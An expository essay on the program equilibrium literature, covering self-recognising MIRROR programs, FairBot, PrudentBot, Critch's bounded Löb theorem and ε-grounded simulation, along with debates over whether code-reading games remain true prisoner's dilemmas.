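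Explicators often start from concepts that earlier explicators have refined. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace a chain of refinements from debates in Plato's Academy to Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument, then to his formal theory of the syllogism. Aristotle's definition left out arguments by analogy and example, which the debaters had used all the time. His formal theory left out still more, since it covers only arguments with two premises of certain fixed forms. The concept of an effective method had a similar history. Before Turing started, mathematicians had agreed to exclude ingenuity and luck, and to ignore how long a method takes. Someone interested in methods in the everyday sense, such as a good teacher's, could complain that the subject had changed before 1936. Turing's success lies in matching the notion mathematicians were already using when they posed the decision problem.

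### Which supports are available for questions about agents

The easiest way to support a formal definition is to list the conditions it must meet before anyone proposes one. Alfred Tarski did this for truth. He required that a definition imply every sentence of the pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, W. V. Quine treated the ordered pair in the same way. Mathematicians need $(x,y)=(z,w)$ to hold only when $x=z$ and $y=w$. Defining $(x,y)$ as the set $\{\{x\},\{x,y\}\}$ meets this condition, so the definition is good enough, even though nobody would have guessed that a pair is a set of that kind. People who study agents can also list in advance what an answer has to do, but they may disagree about what belongs on the list.

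Getting independent definitions to agree is harder. For example, the three ways of making "someone who reasons as I do" exact pick out different people. Two programs can sort every list correctly using different procedures, and two very different people can happen to agree once.

A squeezing argument fails here. Let N be "has the same source code as me" and W be "gives the same output as me in every situation". Anyone with my source code presumably reasons as I do, and anyone who reasons as I do presumably gives the same outputs. The argument also needs a theorem that whoever gives the same outputs has the same source code, but the sorting programs show that this is false. The attempt does identify the undecided cases, which are agents that behave exactly alike for different reasons. Someone will still have to argue about whether those agents count as reasoning alike.

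An analysis like Turing's seems most promising for informal questions about what some kind of reasoner can do. Whether a reasoner can trust its successor is at least partly such a question, and an impossibility proof could bear on it as Turing's proof bore on the decision problem. Whether to cooperate is instead a question about what one should do. Turing could appeal to limits on attention and memory that nearly everyone recognizes, but such limits don't determine which of two available acts is better.

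## Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma restated as a game between programs

The argument for cooperating with someone who reasons the same way came before any attempt to prove it. In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed two completely rational players who each know that the other is rational. Because they face the same situation, they should reach the same conclusion. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared them to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. If both players will make the same move, they do better if that move is to cooperate. Howard found this argument unusual and wanted to avoid the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He built a model that replaces the players with computer programs and doesn't directly assume that the programs are rational.

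### Programs that recognize their own copies

Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once and receives the text of its opponent's program before moving. He took the idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (the numbers that code their programs) written on their foreheads.

An obvious strategy for a program in this tournament is to simulate the opponent and choose the best reply. But if the opponent also works by simulation, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever moves. Howard therefore required every program to answer within a fixed number of steps. Defecting is the better reply to either move, so predicting the opponent may seem pointless.

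His MIRROR program does better than that reasoning suggests. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In Howard's version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect enter the tournament, each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 1 from each of nine opponents, for a total of 9.

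A program can't contain a complete copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution is a text in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. He printed a 37-line BASIC program that does this. Just before publication, he discovered that Preston McAfee, another economist, had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

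*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the definition that later work uses. The programs in a program game form a *program equilibrium* if they are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program.

In the game between Bill and Rose, both could submit the program "if our programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Rose submits anything else, even a program that also cooperates, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same goes for Bill, so the two programs are in equilibrium. They play only once, and neither has a reputation to protect.

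Tennenholtz also proved a much more general theorem. In any game, each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can force on that player if the player responds as well as possible. For Bill and for Rose this minimum is 1, since the other can always defect. By the theorem, players can reach a combination of expected payoffs in some program equilibrium if and only if some choice of (possibly random) moves produces it and it gives every player at least their minimum. In the proof, each program plays its assigned part if all the programs match, and punishes any player whose program is different.

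The theorem therefore covers far more than mutual cooperation. Suppose the shared program makes Bill always cooperate and Rose toss a coin. Bill averages 1.5 and Rose averages 3.5. Neither can gain by submitting another program, because whoever did so would average at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that cooperation is one of many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the programmers will or should choose.

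Recognizing exact copies is also fragile. Howard pointed out that anyone could add a few spaces to his program, change the quoted part to match, and get a new program that recognizes itself. The old and new versions would defect against each other, although they differ only in spacing. He considered it a real problem to find a way to cooperate more widely without inviting exploitation.

Howard suggested a partial remedy, in which a program compares only the subroutine that each player uses for the prisoner's dilemma. One could also write two programs that each recognize the other but not itself, so cooperation doesn't strictly require identical programs. The economist Mikio Nakayama later generalized Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one, which cooperates with a class of similar programs as well as with itself. But someone still has to decide in advance what counts as similar, and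 the program only compares its opponent's text with a pattern, without working out what the opponent will do.

### FairBot

Between 2009 and 2012, contributors to the forum LessWrong tried replacing comparison with proof. In one of their puzzles, a program checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1, and 0 otherwise. Some readers expected 0, since the program's output seems to depend on itself. The person who posed the puzzle tentatively argued from Löb's theorem that the answer is 1. In a harder version, two programs each look for a proof that both will give the same answer.

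After a MIRI workshop in April 2013, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed these ideas into a systematic theory in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program is *FairBot*, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. They credit the first proof that two FairBots cooperate to Vladimir Slepnev, who had written an unpublished draft on the subject.

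Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. Mutual cooperation is consistent with these instructions if the proofs exist, and mutual defection also seems consistent if they don't.

Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The program's definition says that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Here the opponent is FairBot, so the definition says that if P is provable, then P. Peano arithmetic can verify this by inspecting the program:

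$$\mathsf{PA} \vdash \Box P \to P.$$

This is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, and it follows that Peano arithmetic proves P. FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both copies cooperate.

Löb's theorem usually limits what a theory can prove about itself. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, however, the conditional the theorem requires is easy to prove: "if P is provable, then P", where P is the statement that FairBot cooperates. FairBot responds to a proof of P by cooperating, so such a proof would make P true whether or not the theory is reliable.

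This version of the proof treats the two players as the same program. Barasz and colleagues also gave a proof for two separately written FairBots, which shows that cooperation does not require the players to be copies. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the definitions of the two programs, Peano arithmetic proves $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
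2. So it proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. It also proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable, since a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part.
4. Putting these together, it proves $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves $A \wedge B$.

The proof depends only on how the two programs use proofs, so extra spaces, comments or a different programming language make no difference. The two FairBots don't need to search for proofs in the same formal theory, as long as both theories can prove everything the argument requires. FairBot therefore avoids the fragility of Howard's program, at least when it plays against programs that follow the same rule.

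FairBot is also *unexploitable*, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only when Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, as nearly everyone believes, the opponent does cooperate. So in Bill and Rose's game, FairBot never gets 0.

Against *CooperateBot*, a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It gets 3 but could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and illustrate why with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The cold virus could mutate and put that person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma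 in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting friends, and hardly anyone would think they owed that to the virus.

The example is persuasive because nobody cares how well the virus does. Most people would feel differently about a trusting human, but Barasz and colleagues point out that if the player cares enough about the opponent, the payoffs change and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs already include everything the player cares about, FairBot wastes a point.

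### PrudentBot

To avoid the waste, a program has to distinguish an opponent that cooperates because of what it can prove from one that cooperates regardless. *PrudentBot* does this by also checking how the opponent treats *DefectBot*, a program that always defects. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
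- Peano arithmetic together with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for the stronger theory in the second condition. PrudentBot needs it because Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would cooperate. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't rule this out. PA+1 has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects.

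Now suppose that PrudentBot plays FairBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it can prove that PrudentBot's second condition holds. That leaves only the first condition, so PrudentBot cooperates if and only if FairBot provably cooperates with it. FairBot follows the same rule toward PrudentBot, so Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate, as it did with two FairBots.

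When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the only new step is checking how it treats DefectBot. PA+1 proves that Peano arithmetic never proves "DefectBot cooperates", so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The second condition therefore holds, and the same circular argument leads the copies to cooperate. If PrudentBot used ordinary Peano arithmetic for both conditions, this step would fail and the copies would not cooperate.

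CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 4. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent cooperates too.

The table below gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays the program at the top, using Bill and Rose's payoffs. CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for a program like MIRROR, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

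| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program against each of these opponents, except that CliqueBot gets 3 from its own copies.

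Barasz and colleagues proved that a program like PrudentBot must refer to a third program, inelegant as that may seem. Suppose that a program's move depends only on what Peano arithmetic can prove about how the opponent treats that program, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with it, as does CooperateBot. The program's rule can't distinguish the two opponents, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

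PrudentBot does well in the table, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues give a less contrived example, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1. There are also slower relatives of FairBot that require proofs in stronger theories. Any program in the class they studied that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the slowest of these. Barasz and colleagues hoped that some weaker kind of optimality might match people's intuitions about correct decisions, but they didn't find one.

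They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They pointed out that real players don't exchange perfectly reliable source code, and that the computations could be intractably long. The theorems prove that, if Peano arithmetic is sound, certain exactly specified procedures cooperate and can't be exploited.

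### Making the search finite

FairBot as defined above isn't a program, because no program can decide in general whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. FairBot could go through all proofs one by one and stop if it found one showing that its opponent cooperates, but against DefectBot it would search forever and never defect. Barasz and colleagues represented their players as formulas of arithmetic, which don't need to run. They noted that a finite version could stop after checking all proofs up to some length, and that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

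*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016; published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) gives a version that applies to such programs. Critch's FairBot has a parameter $k$, and in its basic form it searches for a proof, at most $k$ characters long, that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it always gives an answer. Critch writes $\Box_k P$ for "there is a proof of P with at most $k$ characters".

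The earlier argument could fail when proofs are limited to $k$ characters. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but the proof might need more than $k$ characters, and raising $k$ changes the program and therefore the sentence to be proved. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of this FairBot would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The usual argument for defection was that each program would wait for the other until both ran out of characters.

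Critch's theorem concerns a sentence $p(k)$ that contains the parameter, such as "FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy". Let $f(k)$ be a computable limit on proof length. If

$$\vdash \forall k\; \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)\big),$$

and $f$ grows fast enough, then there is some threshold $\hat{k}$ for which

$$\vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\; p(k).$$

How fast $f$ has to grow depends on the length of a proof in the theory that a given proof exists. For proof systems designed to make proofs easy to check, Critch expects this length to grow only in proportion to the length of the given proof, so $f(k)$ just has to grow faster than the logarithm of $k$.

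The proof follows the plan of the proof of Löb's theorem, but with bounds on proof length. For each $k$, we construct a sentence $S(k)$ that is equivalent to "if $S(k)$ has a proof within a certain length, then $p(k)$". Combining two proofs gives a proof about as long as both together, plus a constant, and verifying that a proof exists takes somewhat more characters than the proof itself. For large enough $k$, all of these steps fit within $f(k)$. So there is a single proof, of some fixed length $N$, that $S(k)$ holds for every large $k$. Substituting a particular value of $k$ into this general result proves $S(k)$ for that value in roughly $2N$ characters, plus enough to write down $k$.

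The waiting argument fails because of this last step. If $k$ is a trillion, writing $k$ takes only 40 binary digits. The proof can therefore include the limit while using little of the allowed length, and it doesn't need to trace the programs' trillion-character searches. Since $S(k)$ has a sufficiently short proof, $p(k)$ follows.

Two copies of FairBot satisfy the theorem's condition with $f(k) = k$, because FairBot finds any proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent cooperates, and then cooperates. So two copies cooperate when the limit $k$ is large enough.

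Critch extended this to programs that aren't copies of each other. Proofs about longer programs may have to be longer, so his more general FairBot raises its limit on proof length by an amount that depends on the length of the opponent's program. He proved that any two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that the other cooperates, provided that both programs' parameters are large enough. The two programs can have different limits and different code.

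The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. The search can also take too long if the program checks strings of characters in alphabetical order, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs check the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the proof depends on how the two programs are written, so there is a trade-off between speed and the variety of opponents that a program can handle. The paper still lists getting two such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though it conjectures that this is possible. It also lists a finite version of PrudentBot as an open problem.

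Critch removed the requirement for infinite computation, which was the most obvious obstacle to treating FairBot as a real program. It may still take too much computation to run FairBot against a variety of opponents.

### The same theorem can lead to defection

It would be easy to conclude that Löb's theorem favours cooperation. Critch and colleagues show that it doesn't by reversing FairBot's default move. CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. (They call FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".)

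CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. FairBot guarantees only that the opponent won't exploit it. One would therefore expect two CUPODs to do at least as well against each other as two FairBots do.

Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other. Let $p(k)$ be "CUPOD with limit $k$ defects against its copy". If there is a proof of $p(k)$ within the limit, CUPOD finds it and defects, so $p(k)$ is true. This meets the condition of Critch's theorem, so $p(k)$ holds for large $k$. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". In each case, the programs bring about an outcome if they find a proof of it, and the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

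People find both results hard to predict. Critch and colleagues put the FairBot case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent thought the search would run out and the programs would defect. The poll was informal, but it is some evidence that the formal version established something people couldn't easily have worked out from the description.

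The size of the limit also matters. With a limit of 10 characters, a proof that DefectBot defects does not fit, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

Two more programs search for a proof of a conditional. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". CIMCIC is unexploitable if the proof system is sound, because whenever it cooperates, the conditional it has proved is true and its opponent cooperates too. Logicians also count a conditional as true when its first part is false, but in that case CIMCIC defects and so can't be exploited. With large enough limits, CIMCIC cooperates with its copies and with FairBot.

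DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". Two DIMCIDs defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD, even though the rule seems like a sensible precaution and DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof that both programs will defect also proves the condition on which each one defects, so the earlier argument applies here too.

Programs can also cooperate without being certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a random version of FairBot, which tries to prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it succeeds, cooperates with probability $q$. For $q$ of at least a half, two copies with a large enough limit both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$. When $q$ is 0.95, this lower bound is 0.9.

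Their paper leaves some simple pairings unresolved. They conjecture that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, but an argument from symmetry doesn't quite work because the part of the program that checks proofs stays the same. They also left open what happens between CUPOD and CIMCIC. Neither pairing has an obvious outcome that a proof would bring about, so Critch's theorem doesn't obviously apply.

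### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Howard first thought of simulating the opponent, but dropped the idea because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to make it work in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the resulting move.

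When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program stops and cooperates with probability ε. If ε is above zero, some program eventually does this with probability 1. The program one level up then copies that move, as does each program above it, until the original program cooperates. When ε is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The programs don't search for proofs, and the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

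The price is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With Bill and Rose's payoffs, DefectBot gets 4 when the grounded program cooperates at once and 1 when the grounded program copies its defection:

$$4\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 3\varepsilon.$$

A player who cooperates gets 3, so a player gains nothing by defecting as long as $1 + 3\varepsilon \le 3$, which means that ε is at most 2/3. At ε = 0.1, a defector averages 1.3. At ε = 0.8 it would average 3.4, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The grounded program averages $1 - \varepsilon$ against DefectBot, or 0.9 when ε is 0.1, so unlike FairBot it can be exploited.

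We should also check whether an opponent can gain by defecting only some of the time. Suppose that it cooperates with probability $p$, and that its random choices in the simulation are independent of those in the actual game. The grounded program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. Working through the four possible outcomes, the opponent's average payoff is

$$1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,p.$$

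If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff increases with $p$, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it exactly 3. At 2/3 it gets 3 whatever it does. Above 2/3 it does best by always defecting. So partial defection doesn't change the limit.

### Which of these programs cooperate with each other

By 2022, several kinds of program could cooperate without having to recognize exact copies of themselves. Their designers called them robust, but two different kinds might still have failed to cooperate with each other, as slightly different copies of Howard's program do. Oesterheld (2022) checked the pairings among FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

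The proof for FairBot and the ε-grounded program combines both methods. FairBot is defined to cooperate if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates. The grounded program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. Therefore, if it is provable that the grounded program cooperates, then it does. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the grounded program cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

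The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded program fails this requirement because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version weakens the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most $1 - \varepsilon$, the grounded program meets it, and both programs cooperate.

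With this change, and with ε above zero and at most 2/3, every pairing of the four programs leads to mutual cooperation and is a program equilibrium. None of the four cooperates with the program that recognizes only exact copies, because that program defects against anything different and they don't reward defection. Oesterheld mostly ignored limits on proof length for simplicity, so his theorem as stated concerns FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot with unlimited proof searches. He also notes that none of these methods is enough to prove Tennenholtz's general theorem for games with any number of players.

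Both programs score lower if PrudentBot's requirement is too strict. Suppose ε is 0.1 and PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent is certain to defect against DefectBot. The grounded program can't meet that requirement, so PrudentBot defects and averages 1.3, while the grounded program averages 0.9. If PrudentBot required a probability of only 0.9, each would get 3.

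## Whether the game between programs is still the prisoner's dilemma

All of these cooperating programs can read or run their opponent's code. In 2009 a LessWrong contributor proposed an early game of this kind, in which a program cooperates with any opponent whose code begins with the same fixed passage as its own. A commenter replied that this was not the prisoner's dilemma. The commenter argued that seeing an opponent's code is useless unless someone the player trusts guarantees that the opponent's computer will run it, and the prisoner's dilemma includes no such person.

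The post's author agreed that it was a different game, but thought such games were worth inventing because one of them might fit real agents better than the classical one. Real agents know something about each other, so the author thought it natural to begin with a model in which they know everything. The commenter answered that people rarely face a prisoner's dilemma without some arrangement that encourages cooperation, such as courts, traffic police or a shared religion. The commenter thought religion might be the closest of these to reading an opponent's code, since people seem to cooperate more with those who share their beliefs. The author accepted this and added that courts are a less interesting case because they only change the payoffs.

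So both of them thought the game had changed. How much that matters depends on which part changed and on what people wanted to know about the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the guarantee does

Bill and Rose's payoffs show why the guarantee is necessary. Suppose both display FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If Rose can secretly run DefectBot instead, Bill's program still proves that the displayed code will cooperate, so it cooperates too, and Rose gets 4 instead of 3. If Bill cheats too, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Cheating is therefore better for her whatever Bill does, but if both cheat they get 1 each instead of 3. This is the original prisoner's dilemma, with "run what you displayed" in place of "cooperate".

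However, the guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that Bill is honest, that a referee inspects Rose's computer, and that she gets away with cheating with probability $f$. If the referee catches her, Bill's program receives her real code and defects. By cheating she gets, on average,

$$4f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 3f.$$

This is no more than the 3 she gets by being honest as long as $f$ is at most 2/3. The commenter was right that the game needs a third party, but with these payoffs a referee who catches one cheat in three is good enough.

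The referee would have to check the computers as well as the code, though. Another commenter pointed out that the same machine instruction could mean "if equal" on one computer and "if not equal" on another, so two players could exchange honest copies of their programs without either knowing what the other would do.

### New moves

FairBot doesn't weaken the argument for defecting in the original game. That argument compares Bill's two moves while holding Rose's move fixed. In a program game, Bill chooses a program, and Rose's move can depend on which one he chooses, so he can't hold her move fixed while comparing his options.

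Suppose DefectBot and FairBot are the only programs available. If both players submit FairBot, they get 3 each, and otherwise they get 1 each. FairBot never does worse than DefectBot, so nobody is tempted to defect. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay from the same online community, lists knowledge of how other players think as one thing that can turn an apparent prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares are both equilibria, but anyone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Submitting FairBot is safer than hunting the stag, because a player who submits it alone loses nothing. Adding CooperateBot to the available programs brings back some temptation to defect, because DefectBot gets 4 against it and FairBot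 gets only 3.

Game theorists studied conditional moves before anyone wrote FairBot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme by Nigel Howard (a different Howard from the one who wrote MIRROR). In one of his games, which involves no computers, Rose chooses among four policies: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as Bill, or do the opposite. Bill chooses in advance how he will respond to each of these. Suppose Rose chooses to do the same as Bill, and Bill cooperates with that policy and defects against the other three. Both then cooperate and get 3. If Rose switches to another policy, Bill defects and she gets at most 1. If Bill instead defects against her actual policy, she defects too and he gets 1. So this is an equilibrium.

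It is hard to say how people could play this game. If Rose decides to do the same as Bill and Bill decides to do the opposite of Rose, they can't both succeed, which is why Howard had to arrange his games in strict levels. If Bill can see only what Rose intends, he has no reason to expect her to go through with it when she would gain by changing her mind. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this second problem by treating a conditional strategy as a program that defines a kind of player. According to the encyclopedia, such strategies are more convincing if we are designing agents to play the game well than if we are playing it ourselves.

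Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, make the same change of viewpoint explicit. They analyse the program game from the position of the people who submit the programs, because those people are playing an ordinary game with ordinary equilibria. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the question of how the program itself should reason, and they would like a theory of that too. But they think the designers' viewpoint may be appropriate, since we are in the designers' position.

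The program game seems like the right model for the paper's main example. Two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to global warming, each fund counts 40,000 units of benefit. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma. If AI systems manage the funds, and donors insist on seeing the systems' code, then reading the opponent's code is part of the situation.

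### Binmore's objection

Ken Binmore argued in *Playing Fair* (1994) that people who defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are analysing the wrong game. He was replying to the argument that my opponent will probably do whatever I do, because we think alike. Binmore also gave Howard the idea for his tournament, with a remark about Gödel numbers on foreheads.

In two of the table's four cells, the players make different moves. If the players are so alike that they can't make different moves, those two cells are impossible and the choice is between 3 each and 1 each, which isn't a dilemma. If they can make different moves, all four cells are possible and defecting is better whatever the other does. A later LessWrong commenter argued that a situation should be called a true prisoner's dilemma only if one player can cooperate while the other defects. Otherwise, readers may conclude that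 cooperation is rational in the ordinary game.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related criticism by Binmore and Robert Sugden. They argue that rational players can't arrive at mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it is not an equilibrium, and that a stag hunt would be a better model of situations where cooperation is difficult but possible.

In a program game, one program can cooperate while another defects, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, so the point about impossible cells doesn't apply. The point about equilibrium still applies in the sense that Tennenholtz and his successors got a cooperative equilibrium by changing the game. They were fairly open about the change. Barasz and colleagues, for example, describe their subject as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between algorithms that can read each other's source code.

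In a companion paper, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) defend the change by arguing that applications of game theory often neglect what real agents know about each other from outside the game. They present full access to source code as the limiting case of such knowledge. This is a good defence if having a little less knowledge makes cooperation only a little harder. The referee example suggests this holds for the guarantee, since Bill and Rose can tolerate a good deal of undetected cheating. MIRROR, however, stops cooperating when someone adds a space. FairBot ignores spaces, but the theorems about it don't cover a program that understands only half of its opponent's code, and people's knowledge of each other is closer to that partial understanding.

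### The 2023 dispute

The argument started again in 2023 when *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* appeared on LessWrong. The post was written to introduce non-causal decision theories to people who had learned traditional game theory. One critic objected that the title treats any two rational agents as identical twins. Two rational agents can have different goals and use very different procedures, and in that case one agent's choice may give it almost no evidence about what the other will choose.

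Suppose Bill expects Rose to make the same move as he does with probability $q$, whichever move he makes. If he decides by expected payoffs given his own choice, cooperating gives him $3q$ and defecting gives him $4(1-q) + q = 4 - 3q$, so cooperating is better only if $q$ is above 2/3. That condition holds if Rose is his exact twin, but it may not if she is a stranger who is also rational.

The author replied that the procedures don't matter because both players face the same situation, so if one move is better, every rational agent will find it. Another commenter answered that mutual defection is just as symmetrical as mutual cooperation, so symmetry can't rule it out.

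The critic then proposed a test that copies the author's ideal agent exactly and adds one rule, which makes the copy defect whenever it plays the original. The two agents behave identically otherwise, but when they meet, the copy gets the highest payoff and the original gets the lowest. The critic asked why we should call the copy irrational. The author answered that the original would read the copy's code, see the added rule and defect.

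But the critic pointed out that this is a different argument for cooperating. An agent might cooperate because its opponent resembles it, or because it can read its opponent's code. The post's case had rested almost entirely on resemblance, but its answer to the test relied on reading code. The critic would have accepted a title limited to agents of a particular kind that can see, trust and fully understand each other's code.

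Some of the disagreement came from the phrase "complete information", which game theorists use to describe the standard prisoner's dilemma. It means that the players know the available moves and the payoffs, but it can sound as if they also know each other's plans. Chess is a game of complete information in this sense, although the players don't tell each other their plans.

I think the critic was right. Whether the program game answers the informal question depends largely on which of these two arguments for cooperation people had in mind when they asked it.

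### Reasoning alike without reading code

In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter argued, much as Rapoport had, that sufficiently rational players will all find the same answer to a symmetrical problem, so they should compare only the outcomes in which they all choose alike and pick the best. He called such players *superrational*. They cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because of this resemblance, without reading one another's code.

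Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends by asking each for a single move, which he would use against all the others. If two players both cooperated, they got $3 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and made $43 each, while the six who cooperated made $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have made $57. Most of his friends evidently didn't find his reasoning compelling, which counts against his assumption that they would all reason alike.

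Philosophers usually discuss an extreme case in which the opponent is an exact replica. If I cooperate, my replica will too, so it seems that I should. Against this, my choice doesn't cause my replica's choice, and whatever my replica does, I get more by defecting. This is the same disagreement that divides evidential from causal decision theorists, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia there are still people committed to each side. (Real twins do cooperate more with each other than strangers do, but there is no sign that they reach their decisions by this argument.)

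FairBot achieves the mutual cooperation that Hofstadter wanted, but this depends little on similarity. FairBot also cooperates with Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, which simulates its opponent instead of looking for proofs. And two copies of CUPOD, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will, defect against each other. So in a program game, reasoning alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Hofstadter could reply that CUPOD isn't rational, but then he would need an account of rationality, which the program game doesn't provide.

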